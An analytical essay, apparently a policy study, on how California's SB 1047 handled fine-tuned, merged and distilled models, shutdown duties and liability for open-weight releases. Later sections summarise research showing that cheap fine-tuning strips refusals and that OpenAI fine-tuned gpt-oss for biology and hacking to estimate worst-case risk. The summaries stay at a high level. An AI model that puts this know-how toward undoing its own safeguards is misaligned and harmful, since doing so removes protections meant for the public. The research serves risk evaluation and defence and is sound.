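As in June, the fine-tuning rule applied only if the original was already a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos identified this as a loophole. In their example, a developer has a model below a regulatory threshold and wants a more capable one. Training a new model from scratch may cross the threshold. If the developer trains its existing model further, the additional computing power may stay below the threshold even though the total is above it. They concluded that SB 1047 apparently would not have counted the additional training, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which uses the cumulative total.

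Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and somebody then adds 5 × 10^25, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. At the bill's implied price, the total would cost $140 million and the added training $50 million. The added training would be well above both fine-tuning limits, but it would not count as fine-tuning because the original was not a covered model.

The ordinary rule for newly trained models might still have covered this one. It applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and it did not require all the training to happen in one run. If the additional 5 × 10^25 operations were not fine-tuning, they were presumably more training and should count towards the total. This answers Pistillo and Villalobos well when one company does all the work, because that company performed 1.4 × 10^26 operations and it is hard to see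 why a pause in the middle should excuse it. The bill would have been clearer if it had used the word "cumulative", as the European law does.

Even then, the company could have disputed the cost. The bill used market prices "at the start of training" but did not specify which start counted when training started twice. If the price of computing halved during the pause, the total would be $140 million at prices from the first start, $115 million with each stage priced at its own start, and $70 million at prices from the second start. The model would not be covered at the $70 million total.

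The argument is much weaker when two unrelated companies do the work. Neither has performed 10^26 operations, so the model might be covered but have no developer, as under the June wording. A court could have held that the second company, which took the model past that threshold, was its developer. But the court would have had to count the first company's training as the second's, and treat the last third of the work as part of the "initial training" that a developer had to perform.

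The result depended on how the companies divided the training. If the first company had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the second 3 × 10^25, the total would still have been 1.4 × 10^26, but the original would have been a covered model and the second company would have become the developer of a new one. The second company would have had the full set of duties after spending $30 million, whereas in the first example it could spend $50 million and perhaps have none.

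Two unrelated companies that each stayed under 10^26 operations could together have trained a model with almost 2 × 10^26, and a longer chain of companies could have gone further. Unless they had planned this together, the Attorney General might have had nobody to sue under the bill.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed closing this kind of loophole in the federal rules of the time by counting additional training towards the threshold once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute. They based the figure on data from the Chinchilla paper, an earlier study of how language models improve with scale. In those data, 14.4 percent more training compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2 percent, which is roughly the smallest improvement that can be reliably distinguished from random variation. The second company in the example added about 56 percent, so its training would have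 counted. That would have established that the model was covered, but California would still have needed a rule about which company was the developer.

### Changes that involved no fine-tuning

A modifier could become a developer only through fine-tuning. Connecting a covered model to tools, removing a safety filter or building the model into a larger system created only a derivative, regardless of the computing power or money involved. If a company had spent $200 million on software that let Company A's model plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment, that company would have had no duties as a developer under the bill. Company A would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the combined system from causing a critical harm.

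The July exclusion applied to models that had not materially contributed to the other software's abilities. It would rarely have helped Company A, because in a system like this the model would usually be what made the rest of the software useful.

Such changes can affect a model's abilities far more than the fine-tuning that made a modifier responsible. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than the most efficient amount can usually make up for about 100 times less training. If this held for Company A's model, software that ran it more intensively could give it roughly the abilities of a model trained with 10^28 operations. The modifier, having trained nothing, would not have been a developer, while somebody who fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 percent of its original training, would have been.

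Fine-tuning required exposing the model to additional data, but a modifier could also change the weights without any, by editing them directly or averaging the weights of two similar models. These modifications were unrelated to fine-tuning, so the result was a derivative no matter how differently it behaved. If two companies had each trained one of the averaged models, and both models were covered, the result would have been a derivative of both, and both companies would have had duties for it.

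Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, had the opposite result. The new model contains none of the original's weights, so it is not a copy and could not have been a derivative under the final text. Its maker would have been a developer only if training the new model took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In data that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less computing power. At that rate, a distilled model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could perform as well as an ordinary model trained with 2.25 × 10^26, and its maker would have had no duties under the bill. The company behind the original model could still have been responsible if that model had materially enabled a critical harm.

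## Open-source objections to responsibility for other people's copies, and the replies

By the time SB 1047 passed, its drafters had clarified that a company did not have to be able to shut down copies of its model on other people's machines. They had also narrowed but not removed the company's responsibility for what other people did with those copies. Open-source developers kept warning that companies would stop publishing the weights of their largest models. Neither they nor the bill's supporters had much evidence about whether this would happen.

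### Shutting down a copy on a stranger's machine

The bill required the developer of a covered model to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. A company that keeps its weights private can do this by stopping the model on its own servers. A company that has published its weights can stop its own copy but not the copies that other people have downloaded.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* raised this problem with the spring draft. The coalition read the draft as requiring a control that would halt a model and all its derivatives, and wanted legislators to find out how that could work for open models before passing such a rule. In May, a group of trade associations made a similar complaint in a letter published by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024).

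Wiener replied on 20 May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, that developers had to be able to shut down a model only while it was in their possession. He thought this made the requirement easier on open-source developers than on closed ones, since it would always apply to a company that never released its weights. He still agreed to change the wording, and Bloomberg Law listed the shutdown requirement among the provisions he had promised to narrow to satisfy open-source developers.

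The 5 June text was hard to follow. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on any computer in the possession or control of the original developer "or a person that operates a computing cluster". If a stranger ran a downloaded copy on a rented cluster, the definition arguably included that copy, although the original developer had no access to it. The drafters made an exception for models that people had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. If anyone could accept the licence without asking, the original developer did not have to be able to shut down the copy.

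The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exception was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and did not go far enough. In its letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reprinted, the Chamber misquoted the exception as applying to a licence "not created by the licensor", which means something quite different. This mistake supports its complaint that the exception was hard to interpret.

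On 20 June the committee replaced the whole definition of a full shutdown, which now meant stopping a covered model, its training, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

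Wiener (2024) wrote to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the recent amendments made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) disagreed in a letter of 2 August, pointing out that the words "controlled by a developer" limited only the part of the definition about derivatives, not the part about covered models.

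Andreessen Horowitz was right about the wording, but the omission probably made little difference to ordinary downloads. Unmodified and lightly fine-tuned copies both counted as derivatives, so the limit already protected the company that had published the weights. The missing words mattered mainly for a version fine-tuned heavily enough to become a new covered model, and the natural person to shut that version down was its own developer, the modifier.

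The firm's other criticisms of the provision were weaker. It argued that every developer would need a kill switch, because nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered. But a developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to buy, and the bill based the cost on prices at the start of training. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. That would be a serious worry if the switch were part of the weights, but a company can turn off its own servers without putting anything in the weights.

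Representative Zoe Lofgren repeated the kill-switch objection on 7 August, in a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Wiener (2024) answered four days later that a developer was not responsible for shutting down a model it had open-sourced. The August amendments then added the words that Andreessen Horowitz had found missing. The enrolled text from the California Legislature referred to "a covered model controlled by a developer" and to derivatives the developer controlled.

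A stranger's copy could still have been shut down if it ran on a large computing cluster. The final text required the cluster's operator to be able to cut off the resources of any customer using enough of them to train a covered model. However, that control belonged to the operator, and few people running a downloaded model would have needed that much computing power.

The objection therefore no longer applied to the final text, but the problem behind it remained. A company still could not recall weights it had published, so the duties that applied before release became more important.

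### Reporting incidents that involved other people's copies

Chamber of Progress objected that developers would have to report any safety incident affecting their model or "any derivative version" of it. A company that had published its weights could hardly have monitored thousands of copies for incidents.

By 5 June, the reporting duty covered only derivative versions in the developer's custody, control or possession. The committee simplified the wording on 20 June but kept this limit. The enrolled text still required a developer to report only incidents that affected its covered model or any derivatives it controlled.

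Limiting the reporting duty to derivatives under the developer's control left a gap. Suppose Company A learns from a newspaper that someone used an altered copy of its published model in an unsuccessful attack on a power grid. On the natural reading, Company A does not have to tell the Attorney General, because it does not control the copy. The person who altered the copy does not have to report the attack either, unless they did enough fine-tuning to count as a developer. The Attorney General could argue that misuse of a copy also "affects" the original model, but then the limit would have little purpose.

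This went further than the objection required, because the 72-hour deadline began only when the developer learned of the incident or had good reason to believe it had happened. Company A could therefore have reported an incident it read about in the newspaper without monitoring anybody.

The final text did require developers to assess harms from copies they did not control. As long as a covered model remained available to the public, its developer had to submit a yearly statement assessing the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable.

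The AI Alliance had asked that all of a developer's obligations apply only where the developer had control. The drafters accepted this limit for shutdown, incident reports, and the protection of models against theft and tampering, but not for testing, safeguards or the decision to release.

### Whether a toolmaker should answer for a criminal

Open-source developers thought it unfair to hold a company responsible for a crime someone else committed with an altered copy of its model. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, made this argument in a June letter. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a newsletter on California politics, the company had not spoken out about state AI regulation before. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps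 up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his complaint that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers".

On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) made a similar argument about the July text. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share them. The three organizations wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot reasonably promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They also worried that a developer would have to invade users' privacy to control what they did with its tools.

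The letter's more technical objection was to the July text's testing requirement. A developer had to identify tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" that neither its model nor the model's derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The three organisations doubted that a developer acting in good faith could do this, especially for derivatives. They accepted that responsibility for AI should be shared, but wanted the law to divide it according to what each participant could technically do.

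Wiener's main reply, in his letter of 1 July, was that anybody harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size. SB 1047 allowed only the Attorney General to sue, and, as Wiener described it, only if the developer of a covered model had failed to test the model or reduce the risk and a catastrophe had followed.

Andreessen Horowitz answered that existing liability was narrower than Wiener suggested, because contracts govern most uses of software. Where a contract exists, California courts often bar one side from suing the other for negligence over purely financial losses. The firm also argued that the bill added large penalties and imposed duties that ordinary law did not, including safety protocols and audits.

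The point about contracts is little help in the cases the bill addressed, because people injured in an attack on a power grid have no contract with the company that trained the model, and their injuries are not purely financial. But Andreessen Horowitz was right that the duties and penalties were new. Wiener also made the bill sound narrower than it was in July. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists a rule limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat as a change made in August. Even after that change, the Attorney General could act before a catastrophe occurred.

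Some opponents rejected the bill's approach entirely. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories acknowledged the August amendments in a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill, but wrote that it still regulated model development "instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz noted that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. These laws punish attackers, but they don't require anyone to test a model before an attacker can download it. A person willing to cause mass casualties may not care about the punishment, and may be in a country that won't extradite them. Supporters wanted a duty that applied earlier, to someone the state could find.

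### What "reasonable care" meant

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face found the definition of "reasonable assurance" too vague. The phrase described a result, the absence of unreasonable risk. A week after the three organisations' letter, the drafters replaced the phrase with "reasonable care".

Reasonable care describes conduct. It asks whether the developer was as careful as a reasonable person would have been in its position. Courts use this standard in ordinary negligence cases, so lawyers have more to go on, although there was little precedent about the developers of AI models. The final text named four considerations for a court, none of them decisive:

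- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm.

This answered much of the objection that the bill demanded a guarantee. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* had claimed that developers would have to guarantee against misuse. That exaggerated the earlier drafts and was clearly wrong about the final text, because a company could take reasonable care and still fail to prevent a disaster.

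The drafters also eased the rules on testing. A developer had to describe a testing procedure in advance and record the tests it ran before release, but no longer had to name, before training, the specific tests and results that would be good enough.

Comparing a company's protocol with those of other developers could still have put companies that published their weights at a disadvantage, because a closed company can promise to watch for abuse and suspend accounts. An open-weight company would have had to persuade the court that its protocol was just as good without those measures, or that it should be compared only with other open-weight companies.

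The other difficulty was the wording of the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models. A developer could not publish a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and the ban did not mention "reasonable care". A developer might have tested its model carefully and still missed such a risk. A court would probably have considered what the developer could have known, but the wording allowed the Attorney General to argue that careful testing was no defence.

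### When a release "materially enabled" the harm

The other important protection was that the model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The August amendments added the word "materially" and excluded harms that the developer's own conduct, including releasing the model, had not caused or materially enabled.

Nathan Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who makes a safe model dangerous. He said the original developer is not liable if the bad actor could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch.

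This example protects developers less than it seems to. Building a model as capable as a covered model from scratch costs perhaps $100 million or more, so almost anyone who cheaply altered a published model would have found that much easier. Taken literally, Calvin's comparison would excuse the original developer only when the attacker was extremely rich or needed a much simpler model.

The bill did not specify what a model should be compared with. A company would have preferred to compare its model with others that people could already download, because an attacker who could get several equally capable models did not need that company's. That comparison would have protected companies that published models behind the frontier, but not the company that published the world's most capable open-weight model.

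The second comparison also creates a problem if two companies publish equally dangerous models, since each could point to the other's and claim that its own made no difference. Courts have dealt with similar problems in ordinary negligence cases, and would probably not have excused both companies. It is less clear whether they would have excused a company that published its model a year after the first.

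Under this test, a word processor does not materially enable a kidnapping, because the kidnapper can write the ransom note by hand. The maker of an AI model that added as little to an attack would not have been liable under the final text either. The word-processor analogy works against regulation only if AI models generally add no more to catastrophic crimes than word processors add to ransom notes, a question the bill required developers to investigate.

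The July exclusion for combined software applied the same idea to larger programs that people build around a downloaded model. Such a program can do damage for reasons unrelated to the model.

Both exclusions were part of the definition of critical harm, so they affected a developer's duties before release as well as its liability after an attack. A developer did not have to test for harms that its model would not materially enable.

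(The drafters missed a spot in August. The clause on testing still referred to "enabling" a critical harm, without "materially". This made little difference, since the definition of critical harm contained the word anyway.)

### The two arguments applied to one attack

In the earlier example, a stranger spends $1,000 fine-tuning Company A's published model, and an attacker uses the altered copy against a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. These facts are not enough to determine whether Company A would have been liable.

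In one version, the original model could already plan the attack but was trained to refuse such requests. Company A tested the model with its refusals in place and published it when it passed. The stranger's fine-tuning only removed the refusals. Company A would have had trouble showing reasonable care, because it had to test for the risks of later modification, and removing refusals is one of the most obvious modifications to try. The dangerous ability was in the weights Company A published, so its release clearly helped the attacker, and it is hard to see the company as an innocent toolmaker.

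The result is different if Company A removed the refusals itself, paid outside experts to fine-tune the model for attacks, and found it no more useful than models people could already download. In this version, the stranger then fine-tuned the model on detailed plans he had written from his own experience of power grids. Company A would have good evidence of reasonable care, and could also argue that the stranger made the important contribution. The Attorney General might reply that the stranger still needed a very capable model to use his plans. The outcome would depend on which comparison the court accepted.

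Now suppose the attacker used a separate hacking program for all the technical work and connected it to the altered model only to translate messages within his group. The exclusion for combined software would probably protect Company A, because the model did not contribute to the program's ability to damage the grid.

The open-source developers' case is strongest if Company A tested the model thoroughly, but someone invented a much better fine-tuning method a year after its release. The company could not have tested for a method that did not exist, and it cannot withdraw the weights. In negligence cases, courts usually judge a company's conduct by what it could reasonably have known at the time, so Company A should win. But it might have to spend years defending its tests to people who already know that the modified model caused harm.

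The Attorney General could have asked for damages, including punitive damages, on top of the civil penalty. A company deciding whether to publish a model would have had to consider the risk of such a case, even if it had a good chance of winning. Company A would have had only one chance to get the decision right, whereas a closed company whose model had the same weakness could have changed the model or blocked the attacker when it learned of the new method.

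### Whether companies would have stopped publishing weights

The objection that open-source developers made most often rested on this risk. Startups and researchers depended on companies that could afford to train large models and were willing to give them away. If those companies kept their weights private, startups and researchers would lose the models they worked with, even if the bill placed no duties on them.

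The AI Alliance made this argument about the spring draft, writing that liability for other people's uses would make open release "unviable" and that small companies would lose the models they needed to build their businesses. To show how much depended on one company's decision, it noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over a million times and uploaded more than 600 derived models to Hugging Face. Sherman made the same prediction on Meta's behalf in June.

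Lofgren repeated the argument on 7 August, after the June and July amendments. She wrote that developers' "natural response" to liability for downstream misuse would be "to stop releasing open-source models". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face added that researchers, regulators and civil society groups can test open models more easily, so a bill that discouraged open release could make AI less safe.

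Andreessen Horowitz mistakenly claimed that anyone, including startups, who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The firm had quoted the bill's definition of a derivative, but making a derivative did not make anyone a developer.

Wiener answered the broader argument by telling an audience at Y Combinator that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. He also wrote in his open letter of 20 May that almost all open-source developers would have no duties, and that the rest would have to test only models more powerful than any that then existed. In July, he pointed to the bill's advisory committee on open-source AI and a seat for the open-source community on the board that would oversee the regulator.

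Andreessen Horowitz had the stronger argument about the committee and the seat. Both gave open-source developers a voice, but neither relaxed any duty for a company that published a covered model. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for a broader definition of open-source AI that would include models whose licences restrict some uses. This would not have made release any easier either, because the definition did not determine who had to test a model or whether they could release it.

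The best reply to the objection is that a company can't do anything about misuse after it publishes the weights, so the law has to apply before then. Wiener's bill followed this logic. It required the company to test the model and add safeguards before the model left its control, and the duty to be able to shut the model down ended at that point.

On this view, the bill was supposed to stop some releases. If tests showed that strangers could easily turn a model into an effective weapon against power grids, keeping its weights private would be the right decision, even if startups wanted to use them. Critics needed to show that companies would also withhold models that were safe enough to publish.

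### What evidence each side had

Neither side could name a company that had faced a similar rule. Andreessen Horowitz gave the closest examples, blaming EU regulation for Meta's recently announced decision not to release one of its Llama models in the EU and for Apple's decision to hold back AI features there. These cases show that large companies change their release plans because of legal uncertainty, but the firm did not claim that responsibility for altered copies was the reason for either decision. The news report it cited about Apple attributed that delay to the EU's "big tech law".

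A regional exclusion would also have worked badly in California. As Wiener explained, the bill applied to any developer that did business in the state, wherever it was based, so Meta could not have avoided it by blocking downloads in California. It would have had to comply, keep the weights private everywhere, or stop doing business in the state. This makes complete withdrawal of the weights more likely than it was in Europe, but it also makes the European examples a poor guide.

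Meta's prediction deserves some weight because its decision mattered most to startups, but Meta also had an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. It made the prediction in June, before the drafters adopted the reasonable care standard and required that a release had materially enabled the harm, so Sherman's letter does not show what Meta would have done under the final text.

Some critics kept their objections after the amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo still expected the bill to push developers towards closed models. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reports that Mozilla, which had worked with Wiener on the bill, still thought it would make the AI industry more closed and concentrated. Mozilla also feared that the rule for people who updated an existing model could apply to many small open-source developers. That seems unlikely under the final text, which applied the rule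 only to updates that used more than $10 million of computing power.

The bill's supporters offered no better evidence. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, replied in August to members of Congress who opposed it. Gandhi argued in *Setting the Record Straight* that Silicon Valley's history did not support the fear that companies would leave California or stop releasing models there. Wiener said that companies had made such threats before the state passed its data privacy law, and that California had remained the centre of the industry.

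This history is much better evidence about whether companies would move their offices than about whether they would publish weights. A company can stay in San Francisco, comply fully with the law, and decide that giving away its best model is no longer worth the risk. Gandhi also pointed out that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, but open-source developers worried mostly about copies that strangers could alter for far less.

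Wiener and Gandhi had a stronger point about the cost of testing. The largest AI companies had already promised the White House to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If they kept that promise, complying with SB 1047 would have added little to their costs. But the objection was mainly about liability for what happened after the tests, and their voluntary promise did not cover answering to the Attorney General for other people's copies.

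The bill would not have affected any open-weight model that existed at the time, but it might soon have affected Meta's. In August, Andreessen Horowitz listed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B among the models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of the 10^26 threshold for a new covered model. The firm also cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. If Meta matched that rate, its next large model would pass the threshold in less than a year, and the company would have to decide whether to publish a covered model.

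The bill's effect on open release would have depended on models whose contribution to an attacker's abilities was unclear, and on whether a developer could find out before publishing the weights what a stranger could do with a small amount of further training. The final text gave Meta little reason to withhold the weights of a model that plainly added nothing to those abilities, and the bill's supporters did not want Meta to publish the weights of one that plainly added to them.

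## How much further training it takes to make a model dangerous

SB 1047 used computing power and its cost to measure a modifier's contribution to a model. This makes sense if a modifier who does more training contributes more to the danger. The evidence supports that assumption better for new abilities than for safeguards, which a modifier can weaken with very little training. Even for new abilities, the modifier's data and the model's existing skills can matter as much as the amount of training.

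### Weakening safeguards

Companies usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, after it has learned most of what it knows. By 2023, researchers had shown that a small amount of fine-tuning could weaken these refusals, sometimes by accident, even with harmless data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation by Samyak Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" of new behaviour over the old abilities, and more fine-tuning can quickly bring those abilities back.

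Researchers then tried to make safeguards harder to undo, mostly with methods that they applied after the main training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, other researchers could consistently defeat these methods within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, after the model has processed a small batch of examples.)

Fine-tuning in general is cheap by the bill's standards. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it usually costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is usually less than $1 million and sometimes less than $10,000. Someone who only removed a covered model's refusals would almost never have become a developer under SB 1047, and the sponsors intended responsibility to stay with the company that trained the model.

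This result is reasonable if the model already had the dangerous ability. The modifier's training made the harm possible, but nearly all of the ability came from the original developer, so the computing power each used is a fair guide to how much each contributed. It is a worse guide if the modifier gives the model a dangerous ability it did not have.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the original training

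O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would resist fine-tuning better if it had never learned the dangerous material. They searched the training data for terms related to biological threats and removed documents that contained several of them. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The stricter version removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main phase of training. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing power needed for training.

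The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on these questions than the one trained on unfiltered text, but about as well on general knowledge.

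The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted learning the material for more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid the main competing safeguard.

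A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, so the fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. That would cost $13 at the bill's implied price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. The models were far smaller than a covered model, so a fairer comparison uses proportions. The researchers fine-tuned on about 0.06 percent as many tokens as they had used in the original training. The same share of 10^26 operations is about 5.5 × 10^22, which would cost $55,000.

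Nobody has shown that resistance to fine-tuning grows in proportion to the size of the model. If it did, this defence would have protected a covered model against $55,000 of fine-tuning. The sponsors of SB 1047 wanted the original developer to be responsible for modifications costing up to $10 million, about 180 times as much.

O'Brien and colleagues conceded that 300 million tokens is not very much. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expected the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle. The datasets and tests they drew on had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they thought an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble.

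If they are right, SB 1047 would have left out the most important part of what such a modifier contributes, because it did not count spending on data or expertise.

The experiment used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions about biology are a poor substitute for testing whether someone could make a weapon. Other forms of attack might have worked better. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and every defence failed when the researchers combined this with fine-tuning.

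Filtering may not work for every danger either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, because other researchers had less success using it to prevent general tendencies such as abusive language. The skills behind a cyberattack overlap heavily with ordinary programming, so they would probably be harder to filter out without making the model less useful.

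Still, only the original developer can choose what the model is first trained on. A hospital that downloads the weights cannot remove virology papers from the training data. This is a good reason to keep the original developer responsible for modifications that take little further training, at least where it could have left the dangerous material out and chose not to.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

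In June 2024, the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after other people fine-tuned it. A year later, before publishing the weights of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the model could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expertise, good data and a computing budget of "7 figures USD", which is at least $1 million but less than $10 million and so below SB 1047's cost floor.

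The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

The biology version improved substantially on many tests. Most of the improvement came from the loss of refusals and from access to a web browser, so the scores overstate how much new biology the model learned. It scored slightly higher than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the company's own biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

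The cybersecurity version hardly improved. It scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking puzzles, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a long series of steps, every model tested failed completely without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

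OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that neither version had reached High capability. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. OpenAI then published the weights.

OpenAI had cut several collections of biology text in gpt-oss's training data by about half. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without such a cut, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. Halving the material apparently did little, but O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove all of it in their filtering experiment.

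These results show that a developer can test for far more than whether further training removes a model's refusals. A company that had spent over $100 million training a covered model could afford a similar test.

However, the tests could not establish a worst case with certainty, because the researchers had limited data and used fairly simple tools. They also thought that more training on documents OpenAI had filtered out might have produced further gains. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably understated how dangerous those models could become. The results apply only to a model from August 2025, and the researchers expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

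They also warned against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models. Several companies could each publish a model slightly more capable than the last, until one was dangerous even though no company had taken a large step. SB 1047's requirement that a model "materially enabled" the harm would have raised the same problem if a court had compared each new model with the one before it.

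### How much training it takes to add new abilities

Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning usually affects a model's performance on narrow tasks much more than its general ability. They give data for three families of older models, including one that its developers fine-tuned on mathematics. The fine-tuning used less than 10 percent of the original training compute in every case and could greatly improve the model's scores. For a covered model trained with 10^26 operations, 10 percent would be 10^25 operations, or $10 million at the bill's implied price.

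Some methods need far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention one that drastically improved a model's performance on various tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute, or $100,000 to $1 million for the same covered model. They treat such cases as exceptions. They propose counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15 percent of the original compute, which for this model would be $15 million, half what SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost.

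AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning and other later training, so these older figures are hard to update. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of the earlier GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to use more again after working out how to expand the later stages of training productively. But the estimate does not separate reinforcement learning from other training.

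### Cursor's further training of Kimi K2.5

The clearest public example of one company heavily retraining another's open-weight model is Composer 2, a programming model released in March 2026 by Cursor, which makes AI programming software. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, as did Cursor in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

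To make Composer 2, Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's original kind of training on a large collection of text, mostly computer code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. On the company's own test, which uses problems from its engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 percent for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3 to 61.7 percent when Cursor ran both models.

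The gain on a third test, SWE-bench Multilingual, depends on whose figures one uses. Cursor measured an increase from 65.1 to 73.7 percent, but Moonshot had reported 73.0 percent for the unmodified Kimi K2.5.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improved reliability, training should barely increase the number of problems a model can solve when it gets many attempts at each. Cursor found that Composer 2 improved both on average and when it needed only one success in several attempts. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems. The evidence comes from the company selling the model, but it suggests that someone who modifies a model can give it new abilities with enough training.

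Cursor also tested the effect of the first phase on a smaller model. It gave three copies different amounts of further training on code, then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the first phase also did better after reinforcement learning. This supports the bill's assumption that more training adds more ability, at least when the data suit the task. None of these tests measured whether Composer 2 had become dangerous.

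The amount of computing power Cursor added is less clear. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor employee Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the pre-training came from the original model and Cursor did the rest. Others have understood him to mean a quarter of all the computing power. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, and its *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the new model started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor says 85 percent of the computing budget went into its own additional training.

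Converting these proportions into operations requires an estimate of the original model's training compute. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, reports that Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so the rule of thumb gives about 3 × 10^24 operations. K2.5 probably took more, so this figure is a minimum.

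Unofficial estimates are higher. Synopticon Research, an anonymous website, estimates the cost of Cursor's additional training for Composer 2 at $26 million to $35 million. In *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, elie (2026) compares the whole budget for Composer 2.5 to training a much larger model on 56 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The table converts all these figures at the bill's implied price and applies the 85 percent share to both estimates for Composer 2.5.

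| Model | Basis of the estimate | Operations Cursor added | Computing cost |
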